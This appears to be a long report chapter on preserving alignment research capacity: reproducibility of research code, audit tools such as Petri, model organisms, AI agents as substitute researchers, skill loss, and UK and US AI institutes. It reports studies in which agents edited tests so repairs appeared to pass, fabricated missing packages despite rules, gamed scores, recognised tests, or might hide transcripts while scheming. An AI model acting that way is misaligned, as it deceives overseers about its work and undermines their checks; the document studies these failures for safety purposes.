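Most of the equipment used in alignment research is code and trained models, which a returning researcher could copy exactly. But the old code may not run, and the old models may not resemble the systems she needs to understand. Several teams have measured the first problem by downloading published research code and trying to run it.

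### How often published research code runs

In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) examined 9,078 files written in R, a language for statistics, that scientists had deposited in Harvard's public archive between 2010 and 2020. The team ran each file on a clean machine under three versions of R and counted it as a success if it worked in any of them. Excluding files that ran past a time limit, which were about half of the total, 25% succeeded, and 40% did after a simple program corrected file locations and installed missing libraries. (The abstract gives the remaining failure rate as 56%, but the results table implies 60%.)

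Notebooks did worse, though they combine code, explanations and results in one document and so ought to be easy to rerun. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to rerun 15,817 of them. The required software installed for 10,388, but only 1,203 ran to the end, and 879 of those gave the same results as the original, under 6% of the total. The most common fault was a missing software module. Nobody tried to repair the notebooks by hand, though many of the faults would have been easy to fix one at a time.

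Code from machine learning and software engineering seems to run more often, at least when someone makes an effort. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), two researchers tried to run 100 sets of research materials and got 40 working fully and 24 partly. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, selected 39 cases from machine-learning projects. Thirteen ran at first, and 24 did after limited repairs that left the research code unchanged. The obstacles included obsolete packages, functions that newer libraries had dropped, undocumented requirements, and special hardware. Shulepov's study is small and was done by one person, but the obstacles match those in the larger studies.

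Trisovic and colleagues could not show that the oldest code failed most often, and Samuel and Mietchen found that notebooks from newer projects did not generally do better. Much of this code had probably never run anywhere except on its author's computer. Authors also often leave out basic information. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) covers 6,098 code repositories linked to papers on language models, of which 460 had disappeared or contained no code and another 1,778 did not specify what software the code needed. A research group that is about to close should therefore run its programs on a clean machine while their authors are still there to explain any failures.

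### Why working programs stop working

Code that once ran can stop working when the libraries it relies on change, a problem programmers call dependency decay. A typical program relies on dozens of libraries written by other people, and those libraries rely on others. Suppose an evaluation written in 2025 calls a function that a library's developers rename in 2027. Someone who installs the program in 2029 gets the newest version of the library, and the program crashes. Worse, the function may keep its name but behave slightly differently, so the program runs but gives a different answer.

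The best measurement of how quickly old code stops working comes from Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*. Docker is a popular tool for making containers, which package a program with the software it needs. The team took 5,298 container recipes that had all worked in 2023 and tried them again less than two years later. Only 72% still worked. If the same share of the remaining recipes failed every two years, about half of the original set would work after four years, though the failure rate may well slow once the most fragile have failed.

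Programmers have three main defences. The simplest is pinning, which means listing the exact version of each library. Samuel and Mietchen's results suggest that such lists help. At least 353 of the 879 notebooks with identical results came with a requirements file, compared with one of the 324 that ran but gave different results. But pinned libraries miss later security fixes unless somebody updates the list. Malka and colleagues also found that following the usual advice on recipes, much of which concerns pinning, explained very little of the difference between recipes that still worked and those that did not.

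Storing the finished container is safer than storing the recipe, because the container already holds the right software versions. When Malka and colleagues rebuilt containers from their recipes and compared 1,096 of them with the originals, only 70 had exactly the same versions. But people delete containers, and of the 3,620 originals whose online location the team knew, 2,079 were gone. A container also cannot include the hardware, and machine-learning programs often use components that must be compiled for a particular kind of graphics chip. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) identifies these components as a common obstacle. In its tests, AI agents set up research code successfully on an ordinary processor in 52% to 59% of cases, but on several graphics chips at once in only 34% to 38%.

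The third defence is continuous testing. A server runs the project's tests whenever the code changes, and often on a schedule as well. If a library update breaks something, the maintainers find out within days and have one small change to deal with instead of four years of changes. The tests have to check the results, not just whether the program finishes. Shulepov made small changes that could alter a study's results, such as changing how it divided its data, and then ran each project's existing checks, which caught two of the 23 changes.

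Continuous testing only works if somebody responds to the failures, and people respond when they need the program. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) reports on an attempt to run 83 research projects on detecting anomalies in computer logs. The maintainers of LogLead, one of the tools that did well, kept it working for their own research and for students using it in a course.

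### The software alignment researchers depend on

The field has a few widely shared tools, and their maintainers were actively working on them in 2026. One of these tools is Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. It sends tasks to a model, gives the model tools to use, records what happens and scores the result. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect publicly in April 2024 and published more of the software behind its own evaluations in June 2026. Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, helps develop Inspect.

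A companion collection, Inspect Evals, provides ready-made tests. Its maintainers say on Manifund, a fundraising website, that without it people would have to use "unmaintained research code" from separate projects. They list UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the evaluation group METR among its users. The maintainers do some of their work on better practices and tools only when they have spare capacity.

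Petri automates the kind of audit that Leike describes, using one model as the auditor and another as the judge. Anthropic's *Petri* says that a researcher can test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on work. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and a second version three months later. In May 2026 it announced a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

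Interpretability researchers use TransformerLens to record and alter the signals inside a model as it runs. Neel Nanda created it in 2022, and a few open-source contributors have since maintained it. For most of its history, it loaded each model into its own version of that model's design, so someone had to add support for each new family of models.

| Tool | Who maintains it | Main support | What would probably stop first if the field shrank |
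|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | The British government | Connections to new models and services |
| Inspect Evals | A small team and volunteers | Grants and donations | Repairs to individual tests |
| Petri | Meridian Labs | Anthropic at first, now the non-profit's own funders | New scenarios |
| TransformerLens | A few open-source contributors | Volunteers and grants | Support for new families of models |

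Inspect looks the safest of the four because a government needs it for its regular work, much as the weapons laboratories need subcritical experiments for data about the stockpile. TransformerLens looks the most at risk. Without a maintainer, it would be of little use on new models, though its users could keep running the last version on old ones for years. Petri also depends on AI models as its auditor and judge, and if these are commercial models, their developers may retire them while Petri's own code still works.

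### Public and private model organisms

Researchers store a model organism, with its planted flaw, as a large file of numbers called weights. The file does not deteriorate, so a stored copy will behave in 2040 as it does today if someone still has software and hardware that can run it.

The public collection grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model with one narrow fault also misbehaves in unrelated areas. Their main examples were versions of a commercial OpenAI model that only OpenAI can store, but they also published an open model. In June, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published a set of much smaller models that show the same effect, and some of these can run on an ordinary computer.

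In March 2025 Anthropic described a contest in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Anthropic kept that model private, but other researchers later built public versions from an open-weight model. In 2026 a group including Anthropic researchers published AuditBench, a set of 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The set is large enough to compare auditing methods properly.

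Many important model organisms remain private, including the "sleeper agent" models that Anthropic described in 2024 and any that companies have built for internal tests. Developers keep them private partly because releasing one could expose the commercial model it was built on. But if a company closed its alignment team, nobody outside could continue the work, and the remaining staff might not know which of thousands of stored files mattered.

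Public models can also be lost. To save space, researchers often publish only the differences between a model organism and the ordinary model they started from, and these are useless if the original disappears. Most of the copies are on one commercial website, and they can disappear when people delete their accounts. A funder could store the public collection, including the original models, in two other places for very little money. Each model should come with a working container and a description of its flaw. The description should be sealed so that future reservists can practice finding the flaw without already knowing what it is.

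### Studies of commercial models that have retired

Much alignment research is done on commercial models that researchers use over the internet without having a copy. When the developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the studies that used it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw its code-writing model, Codex. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about 100 papers had relied on it. OpenAI then agreed to keep it available to researchers through a special programme.

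Studies that use commercial models are hard to repeat even while the models are still available. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 18 recent studies that used OpenAI's models and had shared apparently complete materials. Thirteen were unusable. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the team ran the other five repeatedly and checked whether the published figures fell within the range of the new results. None of the five reproduced fully, and three did not seem to reproduce at all. Angermeir and colleagues warn that such studies may become "time-bound artefacts", which record what one product could do at one moment.

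Anthropic has partly solved this. In November 2025 it promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly and every model it used heavily in-house from then on. When it retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying subscribers and, on request, to programmers. This was fortunate for alignment researchers, because Claude 3 Opus was the main subject of a well-known 2024 study of models that pretend to share their developer's aims.

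Anthropic's promise to keep model weights does not guarantee outsiders access to them. The company made an exception for one model but has not committed to doing the same for the rest. The promise also does not clearly cover model organisms, which the company neither releases nor uses heavily. It would lapse if Anthropic closed, which is when an outside copy would matter most. Developers could deposit retired models with a government institute or another trusted body that lets approved researchers run them on its own computers. They would need to trust that body's security, since a stolen model could help a competitor or a criminal, but this risk falls as a model becomes obsolete.

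### Frozen mice and living flies

Biologists have managed collections like this for decades. The Jackson Laboratory in Maine stores most of its thousands of mouse strains as frozen embryos or sperm. When a scientist orders a strain that nobody has used for years, technicians thaw the material and produce live mice. Freezing is cheap, and it prevents mutations from slowly building up as they do in a breeding colony. For this reason, the laboratory restarts its most popular strain from frozen embryos every five generations.

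Fruit flies have been much harder to freeze. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center in Indiana keeps tens of thousands of strains alive, and its staff have to move the flies to fresh food every few weeks. If they stopped, most of the collection would die within months. Scientists first froze fly embryos successfully in the early 1990s, but the method was too difficult for routine use. A simpler method published in 2021 may eventually make freezing routine.

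Model weights can be stored at almost no cost, while software is harder to keep usable. Storing software in a container delays its decay, but a tool that has to work with new models and services needs constant maintenance. A funder who had to cut a budget could safely stop making new model organisms for a few years, but should be slower to dismiss the people who maintain the tools.

Recovering mice from frozen embryos takes practised staff, who must thaw each embryo and transfer it to a foster mother. The Jackson Laboratory has technicians who can do this because customers keep ordering strains. An archive of AI models that nobody used would have no staff practised at running them.

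### When an archived model no longer resembles current ones

The second kind of ageing can affect even files that still work. A model organism from 2025 will still run in 2029, but it may differ so much from the models then in use that results from it no longer apply to them. A method that reliably finds hidden aims in the old model could miss them in a new one that reasons differently, works for days at a time or recognises that it is being tested. FLU-CATs had a milder form of this problem when family doctors changed their record systems.

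Petri shows how quickly tests can become less informative, even when their code still works. By January 2026, three months after the first version, its developers had added 70 new scenarios and ways to make the tests more realistic, because models could tell they were being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also gives results for newer models. The third version has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model would have in real use.

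Researchers therefore need to repeat important results on each generation of models. This is a reason not to rely on archives, but an old model organism is still useful for checking new tools. If a 2029 audit fails to find a flaw that auditors found easily in 2025, something is wrong with the new audit. If it does find the flaw, researchers know their tools work on the old model, but they still have to test them on current ones.

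### Restarting a 2025 study in 2029

The original Petri study makes a good example. In 2025 Anthropic used Petri to test 14 leading models with 111 written scenarios, and some of the models deceived people or undermined oversight. Suppose that work on such audits stopped in 2027. In 2029 a worrying incident leads a funder to hire an engineer and a former alignment researcher to find out whether the behaviour has come back. They might go about it like this:

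1. They collect the code, the scenarios, the transcripts and the 2025 scores. Text files keep well, so this should be easy if somebody stored them together.
2. They get the software running. With a stored container this might take a day, apart from any trouble with newer graphics chips. With only a recipe, the Docker study suggests roughly even odds that it works without repairs.
3. They find out which models still exist. The 2025 study needed the 14 models under test, plus others to act as auditor and judge. By 2029 the developers may have retired all the commercial ones, leaving only those with public weights.
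4. They choose a new judge and give it the old transcripts to score. If it is harsher than the 2025 judge, they cannot compare its scores directly with the old ones.
5. They repeat part of the study on a surviving model from 2025, several times over, and check whether the old score falls within the range of the new results.
6. They turn to the models of 2029. The old scenarios have been public for four years, so the new models may have met them in training. The team has to write new ones that fit how people now use AI, and look for signs that the models recognise them as tests.
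7. They build a model organism from a recent open-weight model and check whether the audit finds its flaw. If it does not, a good score for a commercial model means very little.

A competent machine-learning engineer with good notes could probably do the first five steps in a few weeks, and AI agents that repair old code might shorten this. At that point the team would have reproduced a four-year-old result but learned nothing about the incident. The last two steps need the judgement that Leike calls research taste, and the files contain little of it. The former researcher would have to recover it as she worked, and she could check her judgement only against the model organism she had built.

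If Meridian Labs had kept Petri up to date until 2029, the team could have started at about step six and called someone who had written scenarios for that year's models.

### What maintainers practise

Maintaining a tool meets most of the four-part test. The work is real, recurs every few weeks, and has to suit current models. Feedback is quick because a test fails or a user complains. But maintainers practise only the skills their work requires, so someone who updates Inspect's connections to commercial services stays good at software but may never read a suspicious transcript. Petri's developers need a wider range of skills because they have to notice when a model identifies a scenario as artificial and write a better one. I would therefore fund Petri's upkeep before that of a more general tool, although the general tool has more users.

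People who download a finished archive get no practice until they use it, and by then they may be in a hurry. Regular use would give them practice and help keep the archive working. A university course could have students audit a stored model organism each year, much as LogLead's maintainers kept their tool working for a class. The students would report whatever had broken, and the teacher would have to keep up with the subject. The yearly exercise for reservists could do the same if it started from the archived tools.

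Repairs should also go back into the archive. *ReproBridge* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It tested AI agents on rerunning published machine-learning code and found that they had to change the code in 54 of 144 cases when an earlier session had saved its working setup with the files, compared with 113 of 144 when they started from the original release.

The main risk is that few people do this work. If one person understands most of a tool, its upkeep depends on that person staying in their job. Each important tool should have at least two paid maintainers who both run audits with it. The three full-time organisers in the retainer example could do some of this work, since they would need working tools and fresh model organisms for the yearly exercise anyway.

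## Tests of AI agents as a substitute for a human reserve

In the imagined restart of 2029, an engineer and a former researcher do most of the work. AI agents might do it instead. These are language models that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. A funder who could rely on agents would need only money and a contract for computing power, and could let human skills lapse.

### The case for buying computing power

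A human reserve gets worse over time because its members lose skills, change jobs and stop answering messages. A stored model keeps its skills and has no employer who might object to its use. A funder can start a hundred copies in an afternoon and stop paying when the emergency ends. AI companies keep improving their agents for other customers, so a reserve of agents could be more useful in 2030 than today even if nobody in alignment spends anything on it.

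Researchers have begun to test the idea. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as political bias in language models with very little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the possibility that models, which already help develop their successors, could also help alignment research keep pace.

### Ten failures with a score to improve

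In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the strongest evidence for substituting agents for a human reserve. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, the agents had a small open-weight model to repair and three to five public benchmarks that measured the problem.

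Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. It then submitted its code to another copy of Opus 4.8, which checked that the code followed the rules. Next, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's findings and reuse each other's code.

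The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that started at 0.4 and reached 0.7 had closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents had to improve all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

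For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in Petri audits.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

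Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and researchers' results as directly comparable, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. If the researchers had seen those results, they would probably have fixed some of these problems on a second try.

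The cost comparison is more convincing. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost $960 for 48 hours, excluding the graphics chips, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

The agents still depended heavily on earlier human work. People had chosen the failures and validated the benchmarks. In a test on sycophancy, the agents scored 29.4% with the survey of published research and 20.7% without it, though each figure comes from only one run. Nearly all the methods they tried on sycophancy built on one published approach. A good archive would therefore help agents as well as returning researchers. But agents would have no score to improve on a new kind of failure until somebody made a benchmark for it.

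### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles what a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and graphics chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

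They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. This surprised the team's forecasters, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas.

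The agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, and when an idea failed its first test, they quickly dropped it and settled for a weaker one. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They do not seem to have cheated, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but they lacked judgement about which evidence would settle the question.

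Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, but newer models may do better.

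Researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In an emergency, a funder with plenty of money for computing might still find that the best agents are unavailable for this kind of work.

Since both experiments used Opus 4.8, the results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a score after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues left them to decide what counted as progress. An alignment emergency would probably begin with tasks that have no score, because nobody would yet know what was wrong. Agents could contribute more once people had identified the failure and built a way to measure it.

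### Reproducing papers and repairing old code

Agents might also do the early steps of a restart, in which somebody gets old research running again. Three teams have tested this kind of work:

- Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, asked agents to rerun published code that was known to work.
- Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave agents 100 recent machine-learning papers, with whatever materials the authors had released, and asked for one main result from each.
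- Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, collected 193 Python projects that had worked with the software of their time and failed with current versions.

| Task | Team | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun code known to work | Nadgir and colleagues | 100% of 39 tasks |
| Reproduce a result with the authors' code, data and model weights | Salunkhe and colleagues | 41% of 34 papers |
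| The same without the weights | Salunkhe and colleagues | 27% of 33 papers |
| The same without the code | Salunkhe and colleagues | 15% of 33 papers |
| Repair an outdated project without editing its tests | Lin and colleagues | 49.7% of 193 projects |

The rates are not directly comparable because the teams used different models. Salunkhe and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their figures may understate what the best agents can do. Still, success fell as authors left less material behind, which is another reason for a closing research group to store its code and weights.

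Agents can also make human researchers faster. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people working with an agent reproduced results in less than half the time taken by people working alone, a fifth of whom had not finished after three hours.

Success rates can mislead if nobody checks how the agent succeeded. In the study by Lin and colleagues, an agent was supposed to repair a project until its original tests passed, without editing the tests. Four of the five systems often edited them anyway, and between 38% and 53% of their apparent successes depended on these edits. Kimi K2.5 repaired 22.8% of the projects when the team discarded its test edits afterwards, but 41.5% when the team blocked such edits from the start. It could therefore make many of the proper repairs that it had skipped by editing the tests.

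Even without cheating, a project could pass its tests and still be faulty. Lin and colleagues looked closely at 34 abandoned projects that passed their tests after a repair. Only 22 worked in realistic use, and only 12 had a relevant repair with no new fault that the team could find.

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that needed a software package they had no legitimate way to get. Without a rule against faking the package, one agent system wrote a fake version in all 16 runs so that the tests would pass. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs when its instructions explicitly forbade it. In a simpler system that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models produced no fakes in 16 runs. The samples are small, but the remedy is easy to apply, and anyone who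 uses agents in an emergency should give them an acceptable way to say that a task is impossible.

### When the agents are under suspicion

The main weakness of a reserve made up only of agents is that the funder would call on it because models no longer seemed trustworthy, and the agents are models too. An agent with hidden aims could choose a test that it expects a dangerous model to pass, or hide the one transcript that matters. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. But they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also used Opus 4.8 to do the research, approve the code and confirm suspected cheating, so if Opus 4.8 had been the suspect, all three would have been in doubt.

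The usual reply is to use an older model, or one that somebody has checked separately. Chen and colleagues provide some support for this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

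This suggests that a weaker model can help repair a stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's capability index (156 and 158), and an emergency might involve a much wider gap. The agent also knew which ten failures to fix. An older model might share the fault. If undetected misalignment builds up gradually, as Greenblatt, Westover and Khandelwal fear, nobody will know how far back to go to find a model without it. Outsiders might have no access to the old models that Anthropic preserves.

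Using agents from several developers would give some protection. Together, the five systems that Lin and colleagues tested repaired 62.7% of the projects when edits to the tests counted, while the best one alone repaired 51.8%, so they did not all fail on the same projects. But fixing software is very different from detecting hidden aims, and developers train their models on much of the same text.

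*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of agents helps to establish that the next is safe. The plan works only if the first generation is not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden goal. Determining whether it is scheming is alignment research, and people would have to do that research, or at least take responsibility for it, before they could delegate the rest.

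### Errors in honest work

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that agents could mislead people without bad intent. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.

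The argument also applies when every individual paper is sound. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a new model is not scheming, and each of ten papers doubles those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming at 33%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

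In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, a company that wrongly believed its model was safe might release it before anyone ran them.

Bowkis and colleagues base this claim on argument rather than experiment, and they accept that human researchers make systematic errors too. More capable agents may well overcome the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw, but they would also write more persuasive papers, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch. A funder therefore cannot assume that progress in AI will remove the need for skilled reviewers.

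### People who leave the work to AI

Reviewers may lose their skill, or never acquire it, if AI does the work they are supposed to judge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

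The doctors were still performing colonoscopies, so disuse does not explain the fall. They may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The plausible size of the fall also ranges widely, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a prospective trial that followed doctors with different levels of experience, a better design for separating lost skill from changes in patients.

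In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly assigned half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, which is close to what a reviewer of AI research does. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

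Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who mainly had it write the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The experiment covered one short session and tested new learning, so it does not show that experienced researchers forget what they know. The result is somewhat more believable because Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want it.

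Two other studies fit the same pattern. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and that they asked more often when help was made cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The results suggest that supervised contests without AI admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising.

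This evidence doesn't prove that AI is reducing skill across whole professions, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions against reading it that way. But alignment researchers are unusually exposed to skill loss. Claude already does most of the transcript reading on Leike's side of Anthropic, so a researcher who joins now may never read enough transcripts unaided to recognise an odd one.

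### Skills a reserve would still need

Agents can probably do most of the engineering, so reservists mainly need practice in deciding what to measure when a new failure has no benchmark, and in recognising when an agent has abandoned a good idea too early. They also have to trace claims back to the raw transcripts and notice when several reassuring results depend on the same weak assumption. A few members should be able to build and test a small model organism without any agent, in case every available agent is under suspicion. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a paper from the team behind the replication agent Faraday, similarly argues that people should keep the skills needed for replication and inspect what the agent produces.

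Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help. This would make a good drill for reservists, who could do it every year alongside the search for a planted flaw, and work without AI for at least half a day.

They should also run the same exercise with agents alone. If the reservists keep finding errors that the agents miss, the funder has evidence that the roster is worth its cost. If the reservists add nothing for several years in a row, the funder could cut the roster to the few people needed to decide whether the agents can be trusted.

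## The record of government AI institutes as stable holders of expertise

The few people who decide whether to trust AI agents' research would need an employer that keeps them through quiet years. One argument for a government institute is that departments plan their budgets years ahead, so public funding does not follow research fashion. Another is that a public body with a duty to do the work has to replace an expert who leaves, while a research group may simply drop her subject. The weapons laboratories have kept much of their expertise this way for decades. AI institutes are only about three years old, but they have already been through changes of government, name and director.

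### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched an AI taskforce in June 2023. In a parliamentary answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister said it had 14 researchers. That November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profits. It has now worked under three prime ministers from two parties, which is the best evidence so far that a government AI institute's mandate can outlast the government that created it.

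In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the government announcement in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The government also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Alignment remained part of its work. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research.

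DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations". Few research groups can plan that far ahead. But the budget falls by 9% after the first year, and with inflation at 2% a year the final £60 million would buy 16% less than the original £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If it spreads this over the same four years, the institute's annual budget will rise by half.

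Pay is harder to fix. The institute's 2025 job adverts offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, including special allowances that most civil servants do not get. The top figure is a little over half the $350,000 minimum in the Anthropic advert. The chance to test unreleased models from several competing companies partly makes up for the lower pay.

The institute does not appear to publish turnover figures for its researchers, but its leadership has changed often. Oliver Ilott ran it first, and Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in mid-2026. By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI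 Security Institute* (2026). These changes did not necessarily harm the research, and de Zoete already knew some of the institute's early history because he had advised Sunak on AI when the government founded it.

No Act of Parliament protects the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of its department, so ministers could merge or close it without a vote. In November 2024 Kyle said he would make it an independent body in law, but two years later its website still listed it as part of DSIT. The department may not last either. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, belonged to the Cabinet Office and a new business, science and trade department, judging by the address on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

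### The American centre

The American institute has been much less stable. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the federal standards agency. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

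The centre now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", a phrase Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* quotes from the centre's own material. Hacking and weapons risks are easier to demonstrate than the failure Hubinger fears, in which a model behaves well until people can no longer check its work. By the time anyone could demonstrate that failure, it might be too late to start hiring people who understand it.

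In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By October the centre had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI also had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns lasted only days. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July, although *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) paraphrases an official as saying that his appointment was temporary from the outset. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has since led the centre as well.

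The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The government does not appear to publish the centre's headcount. AP reports that staff have left and that the centre has stopped publishing its safety research, which led members of Congress to ask why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

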